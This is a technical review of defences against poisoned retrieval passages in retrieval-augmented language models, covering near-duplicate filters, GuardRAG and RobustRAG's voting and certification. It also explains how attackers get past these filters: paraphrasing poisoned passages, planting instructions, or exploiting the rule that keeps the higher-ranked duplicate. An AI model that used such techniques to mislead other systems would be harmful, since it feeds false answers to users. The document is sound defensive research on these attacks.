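To avoid comparing every pair of signatures, the system cuts each one into b bands of r numbers and examines only pairs that agree on a whole band. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025) derives the probability that this happens. If two texts have similarity s, they agree on all r numbers in a given band with probability $s^r$. They fail to agree on any of the b bands with probability $(1-s^r)^b$. The chance that the system examines the pair is

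$$P(s) = 1-(1-s^r)^b$$

*SomaliWeb v1* uses 16 bands of four numbers. For the two Mount Fuji sentences, $s^4$ is about 0.164, and $1-(1-0.164)^{16}$ is about 0.94. The same formula gives these values for other similarities:

| Similarity s | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of examining the pair | 0.2% | 12% | 64% | 99.98% |

The system then computes the exact J for each pair it has found and treats the two texts as duplicates only if J reaches a threshold, which is 0.8 in *SomaliWeb v1*. The Mount Fuji sentences would probably reach this last check but score below the threshold.

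### How poisoned passages would score

Black-box PoisonedRAG passages would score far lower than those two sentences. Suppose two passages open with the same nine-word question and then each have 30 words of different text. They share only the seven sequences inside the question, out of 67 in total, so J is about 0.1 and the system would almost never examine the pair.

POISONCRAFT can stay below a threshold of 0.8, although it looks more exposed because so much of its text repeats. If the shared part has 65 words and the optimised string has 20, J is only 0.61. J would reach 0.8 only if the shared part were about eight times as long as the string. A lower threshold would catch more of these texts, at least until the attacker varied the template.

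An attacker can also evade the check easily. In a 100-word passage, replacing four well-separated words lowers J to 0.78. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a stricter filter for training data, warns that paraphrases and translations can have low Jaccard similarity even though their meaning is the same. An attacker can use a language model to produce paraphrases at almost no cost.

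Comparing embeddings instead of word sequences should catch more paraphrases, since embeddings represent meaning, but there is little evidence on whether this stops poisoning. In *CPA-RAG*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that duplicate filtering reduced the attack success of black-box PoisonedRAG by 19.2% on average across three language models. They don't say how their filter matches texts, but it probably used near-duplicate matching, since Zou and colleagues found that exact hashing had no effect. *CPA-RAG* elsewhere measures repetition by the cosine similarity of embeddings, and by that measure 63% of pairs of black-box PoisonedRAG passages counted as repetitive.

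CPA-RAG is an attack that passes its texts through several language models with varied prompts. This reduced the share of repetitive pairs to 33%. The same filter then lowered attack success by only 6.5%, much less than it did for an attack that made no effort to vary its texts.

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) removes near-duplicates as the first stage of a larger defence. It retrieves ten passages instead of five, and when two have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, it keeps the higher-ranked one. It then groups the remaining passages by similarity and deletes the most suspicious group. The paper reports no test of the first stage alone, but its results on HotpotQA, with three poisoned passages per question, suggest how much that stage adds. Grouping and deletion alone reduced attack success from 76% to 8%, and adding the wider search and near-duplicate removal reduced it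 to 3%.

### Where matching becomes detection

Exact hashing requires no judgement about which texts are suspicious, because two texts either match or they don't. A near-duplicate filter requires someone to choose a similarity threshold. At 0.98, with one copy kept, the filter still mostly removes redundant text. At lower thresholds, it starts to match texts that different people may have written independently, and removing them makes sense as a defence only if the defender suspects that their agreement is coordinated. The filter is then a detection method, even if it still keeps one text from each group. GuardRAG is plainly a detection method, since it deletes a whole group when its members are too alike.

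Jiao and colleagues measured how each stage affects legitimate passages. With an unpoisoned knowledge base, their system answered 90% of questions correctly. When they added near-identical copies of correct passages, the first stage removed about two passages per question, and accuracy stayed at 90%. When they added legitimate paraphrases instead, the first stage removed none, but the second stage wrongly flagged them as a coordinated attack and deleted between three and four passages per question, which cut accuracy to 72%. The first stage's threshold of 0.98 therefore did not reduce accuracy in this test, but because it lets paraphrases through, it would probably do little against an attacker who paraphrases.

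Other filters also remove clean passages. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested a filter that combined exact hashes with a near-duplicate check on embeddings. It took less than half a millisecond per question and blocked 3.9% of clean documents. In the same study, TrustRAG, which groups passages by similarity to find poisoned ones, blocked 24%. In Cheng and colleagues' tests against PoisonedRAG, TrustRAG flagged between 55% and 69% of clean texts.

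Near-duplicates are also common without an attack. In the Somali collection, 196,575 of 1,077,804 documents belonged to a group of near-duplicates. The filter kept one document from each group and deleted the other 113,896, more than a tenth of the collection.

Syndicated news is an obvious source of such groups, since many newspapers print the same agency report with small changes. Removing most of the copies usually does no harm, and it stops a voting system from counting one report as 20 independent sources. But the small changes sometimes matter. If a newspaper corrects one casualty figure in a 300-word report, the two versions have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.98, and the filter will keep one of them regardless of which figure is right.

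An attacker could also exploit a filter that keeps the higher-ranked of two near-duplicates. They could copy an honest article on Mount Everest, change the mountain's name to Mount Fuji and put the target question at the top. The added question might make the false copy rank higher, and the filter would then delete the true article. Jiao and colleagues tested two attacks designed to get around GuardRAG, but both worked by making the poisoned passages less alike.

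No form of deduplication can remove a poisoned passage that has no duplicate. Even perfect matching leaves one copy of the false claim, which is often enough to mislead the model. Kumar and Sahaym point out that several later attacks plant only one passage.

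## RobustRAG: answering from each passage separately and counting keywords

A poisoned passage with no duplicate can get past both rewording and filtering. RobustRAG, the voting defence by Xiang and colleagues, limits how much each such passage can affect the answer. Its strategy, called isolate-then-aggregate, is to have the model answer from small groups of passages separately and then combine the answers with a fixed procedure. For some questions, this makes it possible to prove that the final answer will be correct whatever the attacker writes in up to k′ passages.

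### One prompt or many

In an ordinary system, all k passages share one prompt, so a poisoned passage can change how the model interprets the others. CorruptRAG exploits this with passages that describe the correct answer as outdated. An attacker can also plant an instruction to give a specific reply to a certain question.

RobustRAG instead splits the passages, in order of rank, into groups of size ω and gives the model one group at a time with the question. By default k is 10 and ω is 1, so the model answers ten times, each time from a single passage. A planted claim that older articles on Everest are wrong then has no effect on the answer from the Everest article. Each poisoned passage belongs to only one group, so k′ of them can corrupt at most k′ answers.

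Larger groups let the model combine facts from several passages, but a poisoned passage corrupts the answer from its group. With k = 10 passages in groups of ω = 2, there are five answers instead of ten, and two poisoned passages in different groups corrupt two of the five. If ω equals k, there is only one group and the system has no protection.

Groups of more than one passage also complicate the proofs, because a planted passage shifts every passage ranked below it. Suppose six passages form three pairs and the attacker inserts one passage, X, which pushes the lowest-ranked clean passage out of the results. If X comes first, it pairs with passage 1, leaving (2, 3) and (4, 5) as the clean pairs. If X comes third, the clean pairs are (1, 2) and (4, 5), and if it comes last, they are (1, 2) and (3, 4). The attacker chooses where X goes, so a proof has to cover all three cases. With ω = 1,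 the position of X doesn't matter, and the rest of this section uses that setting.

Answering from each passage separately works poorly when the answer depends on more than one passage. *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a competing defence, reports that on HotpotQA the answers from individual passages were always "I don't know", since no single passage contained all the necessary facts. Xiang and colleagues limit their method to questions that one passage can answer, and suggest breaking harder questions into simpler ones first.

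The method also needs k calls to the model, one for each passage, plus another to combine the answers to free-text questions. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that it takes k times as much computation as an ordinary system. That is probably too high when passages are long, because each call reads only one passage and the extra text is mostly the repeated question and instructions.

### Voting on multiple-choice questions

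Combining the answers is easiest when the question has a fixed set of options. Each answer then counts as a vote, and the option with the most votes wins.

The attacker in this analysis can insert k′ passages with any content at any position in the top k. This pushes out the k′ lowest-ranked clean passages but leaves the other k − k′ unchanged. The model always picks the most probable next word, so the same prompt always gives the same answer. The attacker therefore can't affect the k − k′ votes from the remaining clean passages.

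Let A be the number of these clean votes for the leading option and B the number for the runner-up. The result is certain if

$$A - B > k'$$

Any other option has at most B clean votes, and the attacker can add at most k′ more, so it finishes with at most B + k′ votes. By the inequality, this is less than A. The leading option keeps all A of its votes, so it still wins. The argument doesn't depend on what the poisoned passages contain, so it also covers future attacks.

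For example, suppose that k = 10 and k′ = 3, which leaves seven clean answers to "What is the highest mountain?"

| Clean votes | Lead | Worst result after three poisoned votes | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everest 5, K2 1, no information 1 | 4 | Everest 5, K2 4 | Yes |
| Everest 4, K2 2, no information 1 | 2 | Everest 4, K2 5 | No |

The attacker's best choice here is K2, which already has some honest support. Three votes for Mount Fuji would not win in either case.

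The lead is at most k − k′, when all the clean answers agree. A proof therefore requires k − k′ > k′, so fewer than half of the retrieved passages can be poisoned. With ten passages, voting can withstand at most four poisoned ones. Choudhary and colleagues argue that every defence that combines evidence from the passages has this limit, because the attacker's version is the majority view once most of the passages are poisoned.

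An attacker who edits existing passages, as in Weller and colleagues' experiments, is harder to withstand. Each edit can take a vote from the leading option and give it to the runner-up. With A and B now counted over all k original passages, the condition becomes A − k′ > B + k′, so the lead must exceed 2k′.

These proofs show only that the attacker can't change the winner. If most of the clean passages are wrong, the system will reliably give the wrong answer, and the question doesn't count towards certified accuracy.

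The calculation also requires knowing which passages are clean and what the correct answer is, so researchers can do it for test questions but an operator can't do it for live ones. An operator can still use the margin, though this requires guessing k′. If an option leads by more than k′ votes among all k answers, removing any k′ of them would leave it ahead, so the clean answers must favour it too.

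### Why free text needs something else

Most questions aren't multiple choice, and the model can word the same answer in many ways. It might reply "Mount Everest", "Everest" or "The highest mountain is Mount Everest". A program that counts identical strings gives each of these one vote, as if they were different answers. In the worst case, eight clean passages produce eight differently worded answers that all name Everest, and two poisoned passages that both produce "Mount Fuji" win by two votes to one.

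RobustRAG has two ways around this. One combines the model's predictions for each next word, and the other counts keywords. The keyword version needs only the text of the answers, so it also works with commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities. It has five steps:

1. The model answers the question from each passage separately, with an instruction to say "I don't know" if the passage contains nothing relevant.
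2. The program discards the abstentions. Call the number of remaining answers n.
3. It extracts the keywords from each remaining answer and counts how many answers contain each one.
4. It drops every keyword whose count is below a threshold μ.
5. The model receives the question again with the surviving keywords in alphabetical order, and writes the final answer.

In the third step, a language-processing library labels each word by its part of speech. The program keeps mainly nouns, names, numbers, adjectives and adverbs, and reduces them to their dictionary forms so that "frogs" and "frog" match. It also keeps phrases made of consecutive words of these types. It would extract "Everest" and "Mount Everest", among other keywords, from "The highest mountain is Mount Everest". The reply "Everest" now counts toward the same keyword as this longer answer. The method still can't match either answer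 to "Sagarmatha", the mountain's Nepali name.

Each keyword counts only once per answer. If an attacker gets the model to repeat "Fuji" ten times in one answer, the count for "Fuji" rises by only one. In effect, each passage gets one vote for every keyword in its answer. All passages count equally, whereas a later defence, *ReliabilityRAG*, uses signals such as a document's search rank.

The threshold is

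$$\mu = \min(\alpha n,\ \beta)$$

where α is a fraction and β a whole number, both set by the defender. For questions with short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.3 and β to 3. The first term lowers the threshold when few passages are useful. If only two of the ten answers are not abstentions, a fixed threshold of 3 would drop everything, even if the two agreed. The second term stops the threshold from rising indefinitely as n grows.

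In one of the paper's examples, with k = 5 and α = 0.3, the question is which animal's females fake their own deaths to avoid unwanted males. The five answers are "European common frogs", "Some frogs", "Dragonflies", "Female frogs" and "Female frogs". None is an abstention, so the threshold is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, and a keyword must appear in at least two answers. "Frog" appears in four, and "female" and "female frog" appear in two each. "Dragonfly" appears in one, so the program drops it. The model answers "Female frogs", which is correct.

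In another example with the same settings, the threshold removes the correct answer. The question is which organisation recently suffered a cyberattack on its unclassified websites. One passage gives the answer (NATO), three describe other cyberattacks, and one produces an abstention. The four answers all differ, so no keyword reaches the threshold of 1.2 and the model receives an empty list. It guesses "NASA". An ordinary system with all five passages in one prompt answers correctly, probably because the model can compare the passages and pick the one that best fits the question.

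The final prompt doesn't include the passages, the isolated answers or the keyword counts. If "Everest" appears in seven answers and "K2" in two, and both pass the threshold, the prompt lists both names without showing which was more common. It describes the whole list as a "word suggestion provided by experts". The model then has to choose between the names mostly from what it learned in training, which may work for a question about the highest mountain but not for one about a company's refund policy.

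### Defining a guarantee for free text

For free text, Xiang and colleagues define robustness by the quality of the worst answer an attacker could cause. Proving that one option wins a vote isn't enough, because the final answer comes from another call to the model.

Let $M(r,g)$ be the score of a response r when the correct answer is g. Let $\mathcal{A}(P_k,k')$ be the set of all retrieval results that an attacker could produce by inserting k′ passages into the clean results $P_k$. For a given question, the defence has τ-certifiable robustness, or τ-robustness for short, if

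$$M(r,g) \ge \tau \quad \text{for every } r \in \mathcal{R}$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ contains every response that the defence could give to any of the retrieval results in $\mathcal{A}(P_k,k')$. For short answers, M is 1 if the response contains the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. If τ = 1 for a question, no attacker within the limit can make the system get it wrong. Certified accuracy is the average of τ over the test questions. The same definition works for longer texts, so if a judge scores biographies from 0 to 100, τ = 45 means that no attack within the limit can push the score below 45.

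M only checks whether the correct answer appears in the response, so a certificate for a short answer doesn't rule out extra text. For example, "Everest, or possibly K2" would count as correct if the answer is Everest.

Nobody could test every possible attack, since a planted passage can contain anything. The keyword method makes the problem finite because the final answer depends only on the question and on which keywords survive. Putting the keywords in alphabetical order ensures that a given set always produces the same prompt. If only a few sets of keywords are possible, a researcher can run the final prompt on each one and take the lowest score as τ.

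### Which keywords the attacker controls

To find the possible sets, the researcher first collects the answers from the k − k′ clean passages and counts their keywords. Let n now be the number of these answers that are not abstentions.

The poisoned passages may produce answers or abstentions. Write j for the number that produce answers, which can be anything from 0 to k′. The threshold depends on j, because the attacker's answers count towards the total:

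$$\mu' = \min\big(\alpha(n+j),\ \beta\big)$$

A keyword that appears in c clean answers will have a final count between c and c + j, since the attacker can add to a count but can't reduce it. So for each value of j, there are three possibilities:

- If c ≥ μ′, the keyword always survives.
- If c < μ′ − j, it never survives, even if every poisoned answer contains it.
- If μ′ − j ≤ c < μ′, the attacker decides whether it survives.

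The final prompt contains all the keywords that always survive plus some subset of those that the attacker controls. The researcher tries every subset, which means 8 subsets for three such keywords and 32,768 for 15. If there are more than 15, Xiang and colleagues stop and record τ = 0 for that question, so the certificate may understate robustness.

A poisoned answer can sometimes get a correct keyword dropped without mentioning it, by raising the threshold. Suppose α is 0.2 and there are five clean answers, not counting abstentions, only one of which contains the correct keyword. Without a poisoned answer, the threshold is 1 and the keyword survives. Adding one poisoned answer raises the threshold to 1.2, so the keyword is dropped.

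The next example uses k = 10, k′ = 1, β = 3 and a lower α of 0.2, which leaves the attacker some control. Of the nine clean answers, seven contain "Everest", one contains "K2" and one is an abstention, so n = 8. For brevity, each name counts as a single keyword.

| Poisoned answers that are not abstentions (j) | Threshold μ′ | "Everest" (c = 7) | "K2" (c = 1) | "Fuji" (c = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
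| 0 | 1.6 | always survives | never survives | never survives |
| 1 | 1.8 | always survives | attacker decides | never survives |

When j is 1, μ′ − j is 0.8. The count for "K2" is between that and the threshold, so a poisoned answer containing "K2" would raise its count to 2 and put it in the final prompt. "Fuji" could reach a count of only 1, which is below the threshold.

An attacker with one poisoned passage can therefore produce only two lists of keywords, "Everest" alone or "Everest" with "K2". The researcher runs the final prompt with each list. If both responses contain "Everest", τ is 1 and the question is certified. If the model answers "K2" when the prompt lists both names, τ is 0, even though the clean answers favoured Everest by seven to one. Under plain voting, a lead of six votes would have been more than enough to withstand one poisoned passage. With α = 0.3, the threshold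 would be 2.7, and the attacker could not get "K2" into the prompt.

This kind of proof also requires the model to give the same response to the same prompt every time. Xiang and colleagues could ensure this for the open models they tested but not for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, so they averaged its results over five runs. The certified figures for GPT-3.5 are therefore closer to estimates than to strict guarantees.

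### What the threshold lets through

The choice of α and β determines how many poisoned passages the keyword method can withstand, and small changes in α matter a good deal. It follows from the formula for μ that, with β = 3, a keyword has to appear in this many answers to survive:

| Answers that are not abstentions | 1–3 | 4–5 | 6 | 7–10 | 11 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a keyword needs, α = 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
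| Answers a keyword needs, α = 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

With α = 0.2, the filter drops a keyword that appears in just one answer if 0.2n is greater than 1, which requires at least six answers that are not abstentions. If the system retrieves only five passages, the filter never drops anything. With α = 0.2, "Dragonfly" would have survived in the frog example and "NATO" in the cyberattack example. A single poisoned passage out of five can then put any word the attacker chooses into the final prompt, provided the model repeats it when answering from that passage. With α = 0.3, four answers that are not abstentions are enough for the filter to drop such a word.

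At k = 10 and α = 0.2, the threshold can't exceed 2, so a keyword planted in two answers always passes the filter. Suppose two of the ten passages are poisoned and both produce "Mount Fuji", while all eight clean passages produce "Everest". The threshold is exactly 2, "Fuji" has a count of 2, and the model receives both names. It may well still answer "Everest", because its training covered mountains. But the attacker could have planted any word, so there is no longer a finite list of prompts to check, and this method can't produce a proof. Plain voting would have certified the same answers easily, with a lead of eight votes against a limit of two. With α = 0.3, the threshold would be 3 and the filter would drop "Fuji".

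Retrieving more passages helps only slightly. With 11 or more answers, a keyword needs a count of 3 even when α is 0.2, so the method can withstand two poisoned passages. But β caps the required count at 3, so three poisoned passages can always plant a word, even if the system retrieves a hundred passages.

The general condition is that a word which appears only in poisoned answers must stay below the threshold. With j poisoned answers, such a word has a count of at most j, so a proof requires μ′ > j for every j from 1 to k′. This reduces to two requirements:

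$$\beta > k' \qquad\text{and}\qquad n > k'\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\right)$$

With α = 0.2, the second requirement is n > 4k′. For k′ = 1, at least five of the nine clean passages must produce an answer rather than an abstention. For k′ = 2, the requirement can't be met, because it takes nine such answers and only eight clean passages remain. With α = 0.3, five answers from those eight passages are enough, and with α = 0.5 the requirement falls to n > k′.

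Xiang and colleagues' certification procedure doesn't check this condition. It builds its list of attacker-controlled keywords from the clean answers, so it omits a word like "Fuji" that appears only in poisoned ones. This does no harm while μ′ is greater than j, because such a word can't survive. Once μ′ falls to j or below, the procedure could certify a question even though the attacker can add any word to the final prompt. The example above, with k′ = 1 and eight useful clean answers, is safe, but an example with only four would not be safe at α = 0.2.

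The published results for larger k′ agree with this arithmetic, at least in direction. Xiang and colleagues found that higher values of α and β gave more protection against several poisoned passages but somewhat reduced accuracy without an attack. In an earlier version of the paper, they used α = 0.5 and β = 5 to test up to three poisoned passages out of ten, and certified accuracy on RealtimeQA, a benchmark of questions about the news, fell only from 44% to 34%. With those settings, a proof is possible for k′ = 3 if at least four of the seven clean answers are not abstentions. With α = 0.3 and β = 3, a proof is possible for k′ = 2 but not for k′ = 3, so any certified accuracy above zero with three poisoned passages would be due to the missing check.

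Raising α can also filter out correct keywords, because they have to pass the same threshold. With α = 0.5 and ten useful answers, a correct name has to appear in five of them. The name of the highest mountain is likely to, because many pages mention it, but a fact that only two or three of the retrieved passages contain is unlikely to. A defender who lowers the threshold to keep such rare facts also lets planted words through.

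Choudhary and colleagues describe a different rule for the keyword method, which keeps only keywords whose count is greater than k′, the possible number of poisoned passages. Under this rule, a word that appears only in poisoned answers can't pass the filter. But the defender has to choose k′ in advance, and if no keyword passes, the system uses all of them. An attacker's word then gets through whenever the clean answers differ too much for any of their keywords to pass, as in the NATO example.

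## RobustRAG: combining next-word predictions, and what both versions achieved

Counting keywords works for short answers such as a name or a date. A biography loses much of its content when a program reduces it to a list of words, so Xiang and colleagues designed a second version of RobustRAG for longer text. The model still processes each passage separately, but the program combines the model's predictions for each next word instead of its finished answers.

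### Adding up the predictions

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability between 0 and 1, and these probabilities add up to 1. With one passage per group (ω = 1), the decoding version works as follows:

1. The program checks how likely the model is to reply "I don't know" to each passage, and drops the passage if the probability is 99% or more.
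2. For each remaining passage, the model reads the question, that passage and the answer so far, and gives its probabilities for the next token.
3. The program adds up each token's probabilities across the passages.
4. If the leading token's total exceeds the runner-up's by more than a margin η, the program adds the leading token to the answer. Otherwise it adds the token that the model would choose without any passage.
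5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the answer is complete.

Suppose the answer so far is "The highest mountain is Mount" and eight passages remain. If each name is a single token, the totals might be 5.6 for "Everest" and 1.1 for "Kilimanjaro", because one passage is about Africa. "Everest" leads by 4.5, so the program adds it to the answer if η is below 4.5.

Xiang and colleagues set the margin η to 0 for short answers, so the program takes the leading token, and tried 1 and 4 for biographies. A model can predict many of the words in a long text from grammar and context, so using its own choice for them does little harm, and a poisoned passage can't affect that choice.

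### Why the attacker's influence is limited

The model can't give a token a probability above 1, so a poisoned passage that repeats "Mount Fuji" a hundred times adds at most 1 to the total for "Fuji", and k′ poisoned passages add at most k′. They can't reduce what the clean passages contribute.

To turn this into a proof, let A be the leading token's total across the clean passages and B the runner-up's. The possible next tokens depend on the clean lead, A − B:

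- If A − B is greater than η + k′, the program always chooses the leading token.
- If A − B is greater than |η − k′| but no more than η + k′, the program chooses either the leading token or the model's own choice without passages. The attacker may be able to decide which.
- If A − B is greater than 0 but no more than η − k′, the program always uses the model's own choice. This can happen only when η is greater than k′.
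- For any other lead, the attacker may be able to insert a different token, and the proof fails.

The first rule is easy to prove. Suppose the poisoned passages add x to the leading token's total and y to the runner-up's, where both numbers are between 0 and k′. The worst case for the leading token is x = 0 and y = k′, so its new lead satisfies

$$(A+x)-(B+y) = (A-B)+(x-y) \ge (A-B)-k' > \eta$$

Every other token starts with a total of B or less, so the leading token also stays more than η ahead of those. With η = 0, the condition is A − B > k′, as in plain voting, except that a passage's vote can be split among several tokens.

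In the mountain example, let the eight passages all be clean and let k′ be 1. The attacker's best move is to add 1 to "Kilimanjaro", which cuts the lead from 4.5 to 3.5. That is still enough for "Everest" if η is 0 or 1. If η is 4, the lead is now too small and the program uses the model's own choice, which may or may not be "Everest". "Fuji" can't win at any of these settings. The rules give these results for three different leads:

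| Clean lead (k′ = 1) | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | leading token | leading token | leading token |
| 4.5 | leading token | leading token | leading token or model's own choice |
| 0.5 | no proof | leading token or model's own choice | model's own choice |

A larger margin makes the proof less likely to fail, but the answer then depends more on what the model learned in training.

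### From one token to a list of possible answers

To certify a whole answer, the researcher starts with an empty one and applies the rules at each step. If only one token is possible, the researcher adds it to the answer. If two are possible, the researcher follows both, because each changes the model's later predictions. This creates a tree in which every complete path is an answer that some attack might produce. If the proof fails at any step on any path, τ is 0 for that question. Otherwise the list of answers is finite and complete, and τ is the lowest score among them.

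With η = 0 the tree never branches, since |η − k′| and η + k′ both equal k′. If a short answer is certified, the attacker can't change any of its tokens.

Biographies do branch, and ten two-way choices along each path would give 1,024 possible texts. Xiang and colleagues sometimes had more than a thousand, too many to pay another model to score, so in those cases they scored a random 100 and took the lowest result. The sample may miss the worst text, so these figures can overstate the guarantee.

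### How many answers they could certify

Xiang and colleagues presented an early version of the paper at a 2024 workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. The *Program* of SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, lists the final paper among the talks given in Munich on 23 March 2026. The models are older than that date suggests, since Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B are small open models from 2023 and GPT-3.5 is about as old.

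For each benchmark, the researchers took 100 questions, or 50 for biographies, and used Google Search to retrieve ten passages per question (k = 10). They then calculated what an attacker could do with one poisoned passage (k′ = 1). On multiple-choice questions about the news, where RobustRAG is a plain vote, certified accuracy was 69–71%, compared with 76–81% accuracy without an attack. The results for short answers were lower:

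| Model and version | RealtimeQA, no attack | RealtimeQA, certified | Natural Questions, no attack | Natural Questions, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, keywords | 71% | 38% | 61% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B, decoding | 62% | 37% | 62% | 29% |
| Llama 2 7B, keywords | 64% | 34% | 56% | 31% |
| Llama 2 7B, decoding | 61% | 31% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5, keywords | 56% | 38% | 54% | 37% |

The 38% for Mistral means that for 38 of the 100 questions, the response will contain the correct answer whatever the attacker writes in one passage and wherever that passage ranks among the ten. An attack wouldn't necessarily succeed on the other 62. The system got 29 of those wrong without any attack. It answered the other 33 correctly, but the researchers couldn't prove that it would still do so under every attack. With 100 questions, the standard error is about five points, so the table doesn't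 show that either version is better overall.

The defence reduced accuracy only slightly in most cases. Without it, Llama 2 answered 61% of the RealtimeQA questions and 57% of the Natural Questions correctly, close to its figures with the defence. GPT-3.5 had the largest drop, from 65% to 56% on RealtimeQA.

Some of the keyword certificates may be invalid, because the certification procedure ignores words that appear only in poisoned answers. Xiang and colleagues give α as 0.2 in their description of the main experiments and 0.3 elsewhere in the paper, and they don't report how often enough clean passages produced an answer for the proof to hold. The decoding certificates don't have this problem, because a token that only the attacker promotes starts with a clean total no higher than B.

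Poisoned passages can't mislead a system that retrieves nothing, so its accuracy is a useful baseline for certified accuracy. Without retrieval, Mistral answered 8% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly, far below the 38% that RobustRAG could certify. On Natural Questions, it answered 30% correctly without retrieval, slightly more than the 26% and 29% that RobustRAG could certify. RobustRAG is still more useful there, since it answers about twice as many questions correctly when nobody attacks, but an operator who cared only about the guarantee could have done as well by switching retrieval off. The guarantee was worth far more for Llama 2, which answered only 10% of the questions correctly without retrieval.

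### Tests with actual attacks

Xiang and colleagues also ran two attacks, again with one poisoned passage among the ten. One planted an instruction to give the attacker's answer when asked the target question. The other planted false text in the style of PoisonedRAG, which GPT-4 wrote and which the researchers repeated ten times within the passage to make it stronger. These are the attack success rates:

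| Model and benchmark | Attack | Undefended | Keywords | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | instruction | 66% | 15% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | false text | 80% | 15% | 11% |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | instruction | 85% | 11% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | false text | 37% | 12% | 7% |
| Llama 2 7B, RealtimeQA | instruction | 97% | 12% | 5% |
| Llama 2 7B, RealtimeQA | false text | 76% | 11% | 3% |
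| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | instruction | 93% | 10% | 6% |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | false text | 38% | 9% | 5% |

Decoding has the lower attack success rate in every row, but it isn't always the better defence. Under the instruction attack on RealtimeQA, Mistral answered 72% of the questions correctly with keywords and 57% with decoding. At least 38% of the decoding version's responses were refusals or mistakes other than the attacker's answer.

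RobustRAG was about as accurate under attack as without one, and for Mistral with keywords, accuracy under attack was nearly twice the certified 38%. But both attacks were designed for ordinary systems, and an attacker who knows how RobustRAG works could target questions where the clean lead is small. Accuracy under the best possible attack is somewhere between the certified and measured figures, but these experiments don't show where.

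### Changing the settings

Larger groups generally gave better answers but weaker guarantees. On RealtimeQA, the decoding version with single passages lowered Mistral's accuracy by seven points. Groups of three removed that loss and still allowed some certificates. But ten passages make only four such groups, so two poisoned passages would be enough to rule out a proof for a short answer.

Xiang and colleagues varied the number of retrieved passages, k, from 2 to 20 and found that both clean and certified accuracy rose as k increased. The gains were smaller beyond ten passages, since lower-ranked passages add less relevant information.

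Certified accuracy fell as the number of poisoned passages grew. On the multiple-choice questions it was still above 50% with three poisoned passages out of ten, and it reached zero at five, as expected for a vote.

The guarantees are also weaker if the attacker can edit a retrieved passage instead of adding one. With Mistral and one edited passage, certified accuracy on multiple choice fell from 71% to 59%. On RealtimeQA it fell from 38% to 28% for the keyword version and from 37% to 23% for the decoding version. The decoding version's largest drop was on Natural Questions, from 29% to 13%.

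For short answers, raising the margin η sometimes improved certified accuracy against several poisoned passages on Natural Questions, but not on RealtimeQA. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the system relying more on what Mistral learned in training when the margin is larger, which is of little use for recent news.

### Running time and access to probabilities

On one Nvidia A100 graphics processor, RobustRAG with Mistral took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as the ordinary system to read ten passages separately. The slowdown was less than tenfold because the model can process the ten prompts in parallel, and each contains only one passage.

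The slowest case was the keyword version on RealtimeQA with four worked examples in the prompt, which took 1.68 seconds, compared with 0.46 for the undefended system. The model has to read those examples again for every passage. With one example, the keyword version took 1.22 seconds and the decoding version 0.51, compared with 0.44 for the undefended system. Decoding is faster here partly because it doesn't need another call to turn the keywords into an answer.

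However, decoding requires the model's token probabilities, which a commercial provider may not supply in a convenient form. Xiang and colleagues didn't run it on GPT-3.5 because they would have needed a separate request for every passage at every token. An answer of 200 tokens from ten passages would take 2,000 requests, and the provider's servers would process the whole prompt again for each one. Anyone who runs an open model can keep the earlier calculations in memory.

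### What long answers lose

For biographies, GPT-3.5 gave each text a score from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a reference that GPT-4 had written from the person's Wikipedia page. These are the scores for Mistral, with certified scores for one poisoned passage:

| System | No attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 78.4 | none |
| Keywords | 64.8 | 46.6 |
| Decoding, η = 1 | 71.2 | about 45.6 |
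| Decoding, η = 4 | 63.4 | 51.2 |
| No retrieval | 59.4 | 59.4 |

The keyword version loses detail at several points. To keep the number of keywords manageable, Xiang and colleagues had the model list short phrases from each passage instead of writing a biography, and the program kept only phrases of more than two words. The final prompt contained the phrases that occurred often enough, without the sentences that connected them. A birthplace that only one page mentions would probably be left out, even if it is correct.

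Decoding with the smaller margin preserves more, and with Llama 2 it scored only 1.2 points below the undefended system. But retrieval is most useful for facts the model doesn't know, and for those facts a wide margin replaces the retrieved word with the model's guess. With η = 4, Mistral's biographies scored only four points higher than those it wrote from memory, and the guaranteed score was lower than the score from memory alone.

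Both versions of RobustRAG completely stopped the two attacks on biographies, which tried to make the text call the person "a good guy" or give a false date of birth. Against undefended Mistral and Llama 2, the attacks succeeded between 44% and 100% of the time. Few clean pages would contain either statement, so this was an easy case for a method that discards what only one passage supports.

### Questions that need two passages

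*Verification Without Sufficiency* (Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a question asking which government position was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. One passage, about the film, names Shirley Temple as the actress. Another, about Temple, gives her position but may not mention the film. A model that reads either passage alone can't answer, so RobustRAG may collect only abstentions.

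Larger groups help only if both passages are in the same group. If the two were equally likely to have any ranks among the ten, they would share a group 11% of the time with pairs and 44% of the time with groups of five. But groups of five leave only two groups, so a single poisoned passage rules out any proof. An attacker can also separate two neighbouring passages by planting another that ranks above them.

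Decoding may get around this, because the model sees the answer so far along with each passage. The film passage could lead it to write "Shirley Temple", and the passage about her could then supply the position. But the program may already have dropped the second passage if it didn't seem to answer the question on its own. The result also couldn't be certified if only one passage supports the name, because the name's total would be at most 1 and the proof requires a lead of more than 1.

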